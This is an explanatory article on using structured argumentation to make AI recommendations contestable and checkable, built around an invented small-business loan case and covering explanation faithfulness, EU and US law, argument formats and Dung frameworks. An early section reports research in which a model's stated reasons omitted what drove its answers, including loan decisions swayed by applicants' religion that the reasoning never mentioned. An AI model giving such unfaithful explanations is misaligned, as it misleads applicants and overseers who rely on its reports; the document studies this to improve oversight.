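# Structured argumentation for contestable and checkable AI recommendations

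## What it takes to contest or check an AI recommendation

Structured argumentation is a way of setting out the reasons for and against a claim as separate items with explicit links between them, so that a reader can dispute one reason without rejecting the rest. Computer scientists have studied a formal version of it, computational argumentation, for more than thirty years. Now that large language models can write arguments in ordinary prose, researchers have proposed using it to control how AI systems arrive at recommendations. A recommendation here is the option an AI system presents as the best of those it considered, for a person or another system to accept or reject.

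A decision is contestable if someone affected by it or responsible for it can challenge it on stated grounds, and a good challenge changes the outcome. A recommendation is checkable if a person or system less capable than its author can test whether the supporting reasons are true and relevant. An explanation alone does not ensure that a recommendation is contestable or checkable.

In an invented example, a small firm asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's AI system can recommend the full loan, half the loan with a guarantee (someone else promises to repay if the firm cannot), or refusal. The firm's file shows that it has made its payments on time and holds signed orders, which both count in favour of lending. The file also shows that revenue fell by 30% last year, which counts against lending, though probably less against half a loan with a guarantor than against the full amount. A competent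 loan officer could defend more than one of these options, and nobody can look up the right one.

### How a model comes to explain its answer

A large language model produces text one word at a time, each word depending on the text so far. Rather than follow a decision procedure written by a programmer, it uses strategies it learned from training on a vast quantity of text. These strategies are spread over billions of calculations for every word, and the model's developers cannot directly read them. If a user gives the model the firm's file and requests a decision, it will write one. If the user then asks why, it will write reasons by the same process, producing text that resembles a plausible explanation of that decision. Many current models write step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves the answer, but the reasoning is also generated text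 and can omit something that affected the result.

The basic reason to doubt a model's explanation of its own answer is that the model has no separate access to the computation that produced the answer (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, *From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what happens inside its model Claude when it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got there, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This does not match the paths the researchers found, though their tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately. The schoolbook method is still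 correct, so a reader could use it to check the answer.

The gap matters more with loans. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a loan officer on pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval, and mentioned religion in neither case. A single flipped pair could be chance, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, but across 2,500 applications the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. A reader of one decision letter could not have detected this small effect.

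An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds as though it does. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can differ between tasks and models. Even so, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of themselves helped other models predict their behaviour, correcting about a third of the wrong predictions in the best cases. But a bank reading one explanation cannot tell from the wording how much of it to believe. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that in credit decisions, fluency can make an ungrounded rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

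### Contesting, explaining and appealing

Suppose an AI system recommends that a bank refuse a firm's loan application, and the bank does. An explanation can help the firm understand how the decision was made. The firm might also get advice for next time, for example that the bank would have lent if revenue had held steady. Researchers call this advice recourse, and it assumes the decision was correct. A firm that contests the decision claims it was wrong and asks for a different one. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), a loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the bank's view that they would not have repaid, while one who contests the decision maintains that they would have.

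Standard explanation methods do very little to help someone contest a recommendation. Suppose an explanation indicates that a firm would have had a better chance of approval if it had asked for a larger loan. The firm might take this seemingly absurd result as proof that the model got its case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with common sense, even when the common-sense rule is right, shows at most that the model's estimates are off somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models err somewhere, and the decision on this applicant may still be correct.

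They find stronger grounds in three places: a wrong entry in the file whose correction would reverse the decision, a relevant fact outside the file that would overturn it, and models that fit the data equally well but disagree about this applicant. For example, the 30% fall may belong to another company with a similar name. That objection disputes one specific reason, so the firm can raise it only if it knows which reasons the bank relied on and has somewhere to send the objection.

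Scholars disagree about how much the word "contestability" should cover. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, and they treat evidence that overturns the decision as a higher standard. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, think contestability also requires a way to raise the challenge and a process for reviewing the decision. The wider view seems right for anyone designing a system, because a firm that can prove a bank's error is still stuck with the refusal if the bank has no procedure for acting on the proof.

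Contesting a decision is also different from asking for a human to review it. The article on automated decisions in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lists the right to obtain human intervention and the right to contest the decision as separate items. A human reviewer may read the same file and the same fluent explanation and confirm the refusal without addressing the firm's objection. A system could also correct the revenue figure and recompute the decision with no person involved. Huang and Grote point out that contesting gets harder when a person makes the final decision on an AI recommendation, because the applicant also needs to know what that person thought of the recommendation. They set this problem aside, but it is the usual situation for a loan officer with an advisory system. Even a perfect record of the system's reasons would not include the officer's reasons.

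### Checking, and relying on what one has checked

The idea of "checkable" recommendations owes much to *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In its maze example, an AI system reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system highlights the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than finding a path themselves. But if the highlighted path does cross a wall, another path may still exist.

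Fok and Weld support this with a table of earlier experiments. In every experiment where a person with AI explanations clearly did better than either the person or the AI alone, they classified the explanation as allowing verification. They made these classifications knowing the results, so the pattern supports the theory but doesn't independently test it. A lending task is among the failures, which fits the invented case. The bank can check the payment record, the orders and the accounts, but whether those facts justify half a loan is partly a matter of judgement, and nobody can verify when the bank decides whether the firm will repay.

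People who cannot check AI recommendations tend either to accept wrong ones (over-reliance) or to reject right ones (under-reliance). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that good results alone do not show that a person has avoided both errors. An officer who approves whatever an accurate system suggests will get good results on average but will also approve all of its mistakes.

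### Where the properties come apart

A decision can come with an explanation and still not be contestable. For example, a bank could truthfully write to the firm that it refused because revenue fell by 30%, but offer no way to reply.

It could instead invite the firm to answer each reason in the letter, and it could reconsider whenever an answer succeeds. The firm can then contest the decision on the reasons given, even if the model's refusal depended on something not in the letter, as with the sentence about religion. The firm may get the refusal reversed by correcting the revenue figure without ever learning what led the model to refuse.

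A decision can also be bad even when its explanation is entirely faithful. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy lending system with three rules. Applicants who are employed and have taken no career breaks count as continuously employed, continuously employed applicants get the loan, and all others are refused. Anyone can see exactly why this system refuses a parent who took leave, but the rule behind the refusal is still a poor one.

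Researchers draw opposite lessons from these gaps. Fok and Weld hold that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decision-making if the person can verify the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Fok and Weld are surely right about the maze, because a path that reaches the exit is correct however the system found it. With the loan, however, an officer can confirm all three reasons on file and still not know whether they, or something unlisted, led the system to recommend refusal. When checking the reasons does not show whether the answer is right, it matters a great deal whether those reasons produced it.

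### Making the reasons produce the recommendation

The central proposal is to build the system so that its stated reasons determine its recommendation. The system puts the reasons into an argument graph, which is a set of arguments with links showing which ones attack or support others. A fixed rule, called a semantics, then determines which arguments stand, or how strong each one is after accounting for the others. The system recommends the option that ranks highest under this rule. In the loan case, on-time payments would support the full loan and the fall in revenue would attack it. The result depends on the starting strength of each reason and on the rule that combines them. If the firm shows that the revenue figure is wrong, the system adds the firm's evidence to the graph as an attack on that reason and applies the rule again.

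Leofante and colleagues, a group at Imperial College London, made the general case for this in 2024. Contestable AI, they argue, needs four abilities. The system must be able to explain its outputs or its reasoning. The challenger, who may be a person or another AI system, must be able to produce grounds. The two must be able to interact, in ordinary language or a formal protocol. And the system must be capable of redress, meaning that it can revise its decision-making when a challenge succeeds. In the toy lending system, redress could mean rewriting the first rule to make exceptions for training or parental leave. How much explanation a challenger needs depends on the target:

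| Target of the challenge | Example from the toy lending rules | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| One output | An applicant objects to the refusal, with evidence that the employer encouraged the career break for training | Not strictly any, though one allows a richer challenge |
| The reasoning behind that output | An applicant objects that the rules count parental leave as a break in employment | One that shows the steps in this case |
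| The whole model | A regulator objects to the definition of continuous employment for all applicants | One that covers the model's behaviour in general |

The group calls computational argumentation "ideally and uniquely suited" to supplying all of this. It bases this on a survey of earlier work in which argumentation handled one task at a time, such as explaining a classifier, revising a knowledge base or structuring a dialogue. The survey shows that the approach is promising, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that contestable AI needs it. The group acknowledges that other formal techniques could help with some parts and that joining the pieces into a working system would take considerable engineering.

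A practical objection is that somebody has to write the arguments down. Freiesleben and colleagues raise it against Algocate, an earlier logic-based tool for contesting decisions. Algocate requires a complete logical statement of the decision-maker's norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength, and few banks have either. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which restates the case and shares two authors with the 2024 paper, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues use a language model to generate a graph of candidate arguments and the links between them. Each argument points to the passage it came from, so that a reader can catch invented evidence. A separate formal solver then computes which conclusions follow. It always gives the same result for the same graph, and it recomputes everything when a user edits the graph. In their medical example, a system recommends a drug because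 the symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition. A physician attacks the second argument by adding that this patient has a contraindication, and the recommendation may change to an alternative.

This differs from the usual practice in explainable AI, where a model decides first and a method explains the decision afterwards. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to ranking several options with evidence for and against each, and describes explanations drawn from such a system as faithful by definition. That is correct for the step from graph to ranking, but it does not cover the earlier step, in which a language model wrote the arguments or set their starting strengths. If an applicant's religion influenced the model, the model could give the fall in revenue a heavier weight, and the graph would report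 that weight accurately without recording where it came from. The firm could at least see the weight and dispute it.

Little is known about how well this works with real users. Vasileiou and colleagues say that current prototypes operate in constrained settings, and that existing benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from text, rather than the back-and-forth of a real dispute. They also leave open whether inspecting and correcting a system's arguments takes a person longer than making the decision alone.

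## Deciding who may challenge what, and what the law requires

Before anyone writes arguments for or against an option, the designers of a contestable system must decide which options it will consider, who may challenge its recommendation, and which parts of it each challenger may attack. The law settles some of these questions and leaves most to the designers.

### What a challenger can attack

The list of options comes first, because the arguments in the graph ultimately count for or against the options on it. In the loan case, the firm might object that the bank's three options leave out a smaller loan against the signed orders, repaid when the firm's customers pay. No argument in the graph can support an option that isn't listed, so the firm could win every dispute about the listed reasons and still not get the loan that suits it best.

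The firm may also dispute a fact, such as the 30% fall in revenue. It may accept the fact but deny that the fall is a good reason to refuse, perhaps because revenue fell when the firm closed a loss-making shop. It may accept the reason but think the bank gave it too much weight. Or it may object to the rule that combines the reasons. For example, if one serious negative outweighs any number of positives, the bank will turn away almost every firm that has had a bad year.

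Disputing a fact is different from disputing a reason. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) shows why with the example of a loan refused partly because of the applicant's age. Mentioning age may explain the refusal, but it does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. To justify it, the bank would have to show that the refusal follows from an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to be of legal age and loans to end before the borrower retires.

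The same paper lists seven kinds of argument that a challenger might use. A challenger might argue that the decision is unfair, that it breaks a norm, or that it rests on a factual error. They might also argue that the bank chose the wrong norm or misapplied the right one, that it put something in the wrong category (counting adult children as dependants, for example), or that it approved someone with the same characteristics. The last kind is a counterexample, in which the bank claims there is only one way to do something and the applicant names another. The firm would use this to attack the list of options. Dignum and colleagues call their list of arguments illustrative. They add that an institution that wants a computer to help arbitrate disputes would need a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and that people should be able to contest that list too.

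They also describe how a dispute could unfold. The bank starts with a bare claim, such as "Your loan should be rejected." The applicant only has to deny it, and the bank must then give a reason. The applicant can dispute that reason's premises in the same way, until the argument reaches facts in the file, such as a date of birth on an identity card. If the bank runs out of adequate answers, the appeal succeeds. This division of work seems sensible because an applicant who has seen only a refusal letter can start a challenge without guessing the bank's reasons. The group cites a prototype arbitrator built on these ideas but acknowledges that the approach still needs to be tested empirically.

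Their scheme assumes that outsiders can see only the system's inputs and outputs. A challenger can then question the data, the outcome, or the algorithm's overall fairness and consistency, but cannot object that one particular reason counted for too much. An argument graph makes that objection possible, provided the bank lets the challenger see the graph.

### Who may challenge

The person affected by a decision is the obvious one to challenge it. To learn what people expect from a right to challenge, Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The government had proposed that anyone affected by an algorithm should have an efficient process for challenging its "use or output". Many submitters wanted the process to also cover the system's design, its training data, its decision rules, its effects on groups and the part played by any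 human decision-maker. Some also doubted that individuals could manage such a challenge. For instance, a refused applicant could not have spotted the religious bias in the lending test described earlier.

Some submissions therefore proposed class actions, or allowing governments, lawyers and other groups to act for the person affected. The Victorian information commissioner's office proposed extending the right to people whom an algorithm might affect in future. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are much better evidence of what institutions consider a fair process than of what refused applicants want.

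Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows how individual appeals can fail as the main safeguard. Lyons and colleagues recount that for four years the government automatically matched welfare payments to tax returns and sent debt notices, leaving recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Some appealed to a tribunal and won, in some cases because of flaws in the whole system, but the government kept using it. Many others never appealed. It took a class action for the government to concede that the scheme was unlawful and agree to refund the payments.

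This is a strong argument for giving an auditor or regulator a separate right to challenge. Dignum and colleagues similarly distinguish appeals from audits. The people affected bring appeals, which may change the outcome of one case (a local challenge), while authorised third parties carry out audits, which may change the algorithm for everyone (a global challenge). Robodebt suggests that the two should be linked, so that repeated successful appeals on the same ground lead to an audit.

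The official or clinician who makes the decision has no obvious place in that scheme, which treats the organisation as part of the black box. Yet this person can challenge a recommendation before it harms anyone, and often knows things that are not in the file, as a loan officer might after visiting the firm. Health-sector submissions in the Australian study considered how clinicians could contest an AI system's output from inside the system, but most submissions pictured an appeal to a human reviewer after the decision.

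Another AI system could also challenge a recommendation, although every approach Leofante and colleagues found in their survey of contestable AI research assumed a human challenger. Lyons and colleagues mention legal scholar Marco Almada's proposal that a trusted third party use an algorithm to review decisions automatically. The algorithm could check whether a bank had followed its own rules without revealing trade secrets to the applicant, and it could handle too many cases for human reviewers to keep up with. People might object to the algorithm for the same reasons they object to the original system.

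Every additional right to challenge has drawbacks. One submission asked whether many objections at once would block decision-making and prolong hardship for the people objecting, and Adobe warned that a duty to run internal reviews could burden small businesses. Challenges to weights are a particular problem because every applicant would like its own bad year to count for less. A bank could reasonably require a specific ground for challenging a weight, for example that the bank gave the same fall in revenue less weight when it assessed a similar firm.

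### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If an organisation makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The article prescribes no procedure. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance on it suggests that the organisation review the decision internally, but doesn't specify how.

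A person can ask for reasons under Article 15(1)(h), which covers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and its significance and likely consequences.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21) made it much harder for a bank to argue that neither article applies when a loan officer makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The case concerned a score that one company sold to another,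 so it does not directly settle how the law treats a bank's in-house system. Still, a bank whose officers almost always accept the system's recommendation cannot safely assume that their approval keeps it outside Article 22.

The court clarified what counts as meaningful information in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

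The court connected this right to the right to contest, reasoning that people cannot properly challenge a decision they do not understand. But it also suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how much different data would have changed the result. Lyons and colleagues warn that such counterfactual explanations are unlikely to give people enough information to contest a decision in court. The firm, for example, would not learn from such an explanation whether the bank considered its signed orders.

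The GDPR protects people, not companies as such. If the firm's owner trades in their own name, the owner has these rights. If the firm is a limited company, it cannot invoke them, but an individual who offers to guarantee half the loan may be able to if the bank runs an automated check on that person.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places its main obligations on high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. A system that assesses only companies does not fit that description.

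Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as the loan officer. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must be supplied to the organisation using it in a form that lets these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to over-reliance. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. The article does not require the system to give reasons for and against each option, and it gives the applicant no right of appeal.

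The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out an applicant's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made the decision, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, which can include decisions a person made with AI advice. The decision must also significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most for decisions the GDPR's right to explanation does not cover, such as those of a loan officer who really does weigh the system's advice. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge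 decisions effectively. Article 86 itself gives no right to a review or a new decision.

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason given in the law is that technical standards were missing. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so developers still have no official standard for human oversight.

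If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before the start date, the Act will apply to its suppliers and users only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private bank could therefore install a lending system in 2027, make no significant design changes, and never come under Article 14.

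Article 86's effect in December 2026 is unclear. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right does not yet cover any.

### A contrast from the United States

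In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, and it covers business applicants, though larger businesses must request the reasons in writing. The invented firm could therefore obtain reasons in the United States even as a limited company. But the Act does not entitle it to a human review or oblige the lender to reconsider.

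None of these laws requires a lender to arrange its reasons in a graph of attacks and supports or to calculate its recommendation from that graph. A short letter could satisfy the American rule, and perhaps Article 86. If a graph did determine the recommendation, it could help a bank comply, particularly with the duty to explain the procedure it actually applied. The bank must still offer human intervention wherever Article 22(3) applies.

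In the loan case, the bank might divide the rights as shown below, which goes further than any of these laws. The firm can challenge whatever it knows about its own business. It can rarely see other firms' files, so it may need the auditor's help to show that the bank weighed reasons inconsistently. Only the auditor can demand a change to the combining rule, because that would affect every later applicant. The second AI can object to anything, but a person decides what to do about its objections.

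| Part under attack | Example | Firm | Loan officer | Auditor | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The 30% fall in revenue belongs to another company | Yes, with documents | Yes | Yes, by sampling files | Yes, by comparing the file with the accounts |
| A reason | Revenue fell because the firm closed a loss-making shop, so the fall says little about repayment | Yes | Yes | Yes, including reasons the law forbids | Yes |
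| A weight | The bank counted the same fall for less at a similar firm | Yes, with a comparable case | Yes, with a written explanation | Yes, across many cases | Yes, by flagging inconsistencies |
| The list of options | The bank could lend a smaller sum against the signed orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a suggestion to the officer |
| The combining rule | One serious negative outweighs any number of positives | Only by complaint to the auditor | Only by referral to the auditor | Yes | Only by report to the auditor |

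## Choosing a format for the arguments

The format of the arguments limits which challenges are possible. A firm can dispute the weight of a reason, or the step from a fact to a conclusion, only if the bank has written it down. Formats range from a list on paper to a set of logical rules that a computer evaluates. More formal ones generally let a challenger do more, but they take more work to fill in.

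### Lists and Toulmin's model

The simplest format is a list of pros and cons for each option. Benjamin Franklin described a version in a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley. Franklin wrote the reasons for and against in two columns over several days, struck out reasons on opposite sides that seemed equal in weight, and looked at what remained. In the loan case, the on-time payments and signed orders would go in the column for the full loan, and the fall in revenue would go in the column against it.

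Anyone can write such a list, and the firm can easily add a missing reason or point out a false one. But the list doesn't show why a fall in revenue counts against lending, so a firm that accepts the figure has nothing else to challenge. The list also has no place for replies. If the firm answers that revenue fell because it closed a loss-making shop, the answer has to go in the "for" column, even though closing a shop isn't itself a reason to lend.

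The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a fuller format in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), a book that Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, in *Argumentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, credit with giving theories of argument more practical substance. Toulmin divided an argument into six parts:

| Part | What it does | The revenue argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The bank should refuse the full loan |
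| Data | Gives the facts behind the claim | Revenue fell by 30% last year |
| Warrant | Links the data to the claim | Firms whose revenue has dropped sharply often fall behind on loans of this size |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | The bank's records of earlier loans to small firms |
| Qualifier | Says how firmly the claim holds | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Names the exceptions | Unless a one-off event, such as closing a loss-making shop, explains the fall |

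The firm can now accept the data but attack the warrant, and ask to see the loan records that are supposed to back the warrant. If the bank has no such records, the warrant lacks that backing. The bank must also state some exceptions in advance in the rebuttal line, and the firm can try to show that one applies.

Filling in six parts for every reason takes time, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence is data, warrant or backing. The model also covers one argument at a time and has no method for combining a "probably" against the loan with another "probably" in favour.

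### Issue-based systems and argument maps

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel designed the issue-based information system in 1970 for planning problems that have no agreed right answer. It records a discussion as issues, positions and arguments. An issue is a question, such as what the bank should offer the firm. Positions are possible answers, such as the bank's three options, and arguments support or oppose them.

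Participants can add positions and issues as they go, which makes the format unusually good for challenging the list of options. The firm could propose a smaller loan against its signed orders, alongside the bank's three options. It could also raise a separate issue about whether the revenue figure belongs to the right company. But discussions can keep growing, and the format has no rule for settling an issue, so someone still has to read everything and decide.

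An argument map is a diagram with a claim at the top, reasons beneath it, and objections attached to the particular reasons they dispute. The closure of the shop would appear as an objection to the revenue argument. The map looks much like an argument graph, but nothing computes a result from it. Wieten says in *Bridging the gap between informal sense-making tools* that argument diagrams in general help people set out their reasoning but do not support automated reasoning with their contents. If the firm adds an objection, a loan officer must judge by eye whether the recommendation should change, and another officer might judge differently.

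### Argument schemes and critical questions

Many everyday arguments follow a small number of patterns. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued these patterns, called argument schemes, and attached to each a set of critical questions that test it. The revenue argument fits the scheme for argument from sign:

- **General premise:** A sharp fall in revenue is usually a sign that a firm will struggle to repay.
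- **Particular premise:** This firm's revenue fell by 30%.
- **Conclusion:** This firm will struggle to repay.

For this scheme, Walton asks how strongly the sign is associated with what it indicates, and whether something else would explain the sign better. Here the first question is how many firms with similar falls defaulted. In response to the second, the firm can bring up the closed shop. The firm can also challenge the truth of any premise.

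Schemes are particularly useful to a challenger with no experience of arguing with banks, because they come with ready-made questions. The designers must decide whether asking a question is enough to suspend the argument until the bank answers, which favours the firm, or whether the firm must first produce evidence, which favours the bank.

Somebody also has to choose the right scheme, and the same argument can fit more than one. The choice affects which questions are relevant. If the bank treats the fall in revenue as a cause of future missed payments, the firm would ask whether something could prevent those missed payments, such as the money due from its signed orders.

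### Whether structure helps people reason

If these formats alone made people reason better, a bank would benefit from them even before a computer evaluated anything. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from intelligence work, where analysts use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

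An analyst using ACH draws a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. After removing evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, the analyst favours the one with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial questions on which analysts want to "leave an audit trail".

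Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this with 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to train in ACH and use it, and let the other half work as they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues such as the languages he spoke. The task supplied all the relevant probabilities. A standard calculation that treats the clues as independent gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the most likely tribe and a 31% chance for the runner-up.

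| Result | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the conclusion | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% (of the 16 whose work allowed a check) |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |

The training made analysts more thorough in some ways but not noticeably more accurate, although a trial this small could miss a moderate effect in either direction. More worrying for contestability, over a third of the ACH group reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own table. Anyone who challenged an entry in one of those tables would have been disputing reasoning that hadn't determined the conclusion, and unfaithful explanations from AI systems have the same problem.

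Of the 25 untrained analysts, 20 reorganised the information on their own initiative, and 16 of those drew a table, so the trial did not compare structure with no structure. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule in Heuer's method about counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the trial did not fully test that method either. Most of the other trained analysts counted evidence both for and against, which was arguably wiser.

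The analysts' questionnaire answers suggest that the difficulty lay in combining the clues. Those using ACH were much better than the untrained group at rating how informative each clue was, with an average correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and a mathematical measure, against 0.17. But their probabilities for the four tribes, which should have added up to 100%, came to 177% on average. The untrained group's came to 154%, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities just enough to total 100%, the average error across both groups fell by 35%.

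This is a reason to leave the combining step to a fixed calculation, at least when a correct one exists. One existed for this task but not for the loan case, where nobody has supplied the probabilities.

Dhami and colleagues also describe a study of 20 students by Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015), who added argument schemes and critical questions to ACH. Students using the expanded version searched more completely, stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned in a more repeatable way. It is unclear whether they would also reach more accurate conclusions.

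Research on argument mapping in teaching is more encouraging. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to map arguments from philosophy papers. On logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, the seminar students improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group, a large effect for a university course.

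The researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so those who took it may have been more eager to improve. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull reanalysed the data in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, using three methods that adjust for measured differences between the groups. They still found that the training helped, but these methods cannot adjust for unmeasured differences. The students also received individual feedback every week, and the study cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the maps.

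This research also gives little guidance on which kind of diagram a bank should use. Barstow, Fazio and colleagues (2016) note in *The Impacts of Domain-General vs. Domain-Specific Diagramming Tools on Writing* that most studies have only compared diagramming with no diagramming. A loan applicant will probably see one map, once, with no training, so the teaching results are a better reason to train loan officers in mapping than to expect maps to help applicants.

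### Dung's abstract frameworks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work out which arguments stand without looking at their content. An abstract argumentation framework contains only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Three definitions do most of the work:

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set **defends** an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
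- The **grounded extension** is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. It is always conflict-free, and every framework has exactly one.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) gives the standard procedure for finding the grounded extension. The procedure starts with the empty set and repeatedly replaces the current set with all the arguments that set defends, until nothing changes.

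Suppose the loan dispute contains three arguments:

- **A:** Revenue fell by 30%, so the bank should refuse.
- **B:** Revenue fell because the firm closed a loss-making shop, so the fall says little about repayment.
- **C:** The shop's accounts show a profit, so it was not loss-making.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The empty set cannot attack anything, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. C is the only one. The set becomes {C}.
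2. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so {C} defends A. C still has no attackers. The set becomes {A, C}.
3. B has one attacker, C, and neither A nor C attacks C, so the set does not defend B. The set is still {A, C}, and the procedure stops.

The bank's argument for refusal therefore stands. The order of the steps also helps to explain why, since A is accepted only after C has defeated B. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023), Lars Bengel proposes that the sequence in which arguments become acceptable is a better explanation than the final set alone. Borg and Bex (2020), in *Good Explanations for Formal Argumentation*, think that lay users need a compact explanation of the one conclusion that concerns them.

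Now suppose the firm adds a fourth argument, D, which attacks C: the shop's accounts leave out its rent, which the head office paid. The same procedure gives {D} and then {B, D}. C is defeated, so B is accepted again and the argument for refusal fails. The firm has changed the result by adding one argument, and anyone can repeat the calculation by hand.

The framework records only that D attacks C and that nothing attacks D. It would treat an absurd objection the same way if nobody had answered it. A bank using this format would need a procedure for checking evidence before adding an argument to the framework, and the outcome could depend heavily on that procedure.

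### What a framework without weights leaves out

The loan case also contains a conflict that this method cannot settle. The firm's payment record is a reason to lend, and its fall in revenue is a reason to refuse. Both facts can be true, but the bank cannot both lend and refuse, so the two arguments attack each other. Since neither argument is unattacked, the grounded extension is empty and the framework produces no recommendation.

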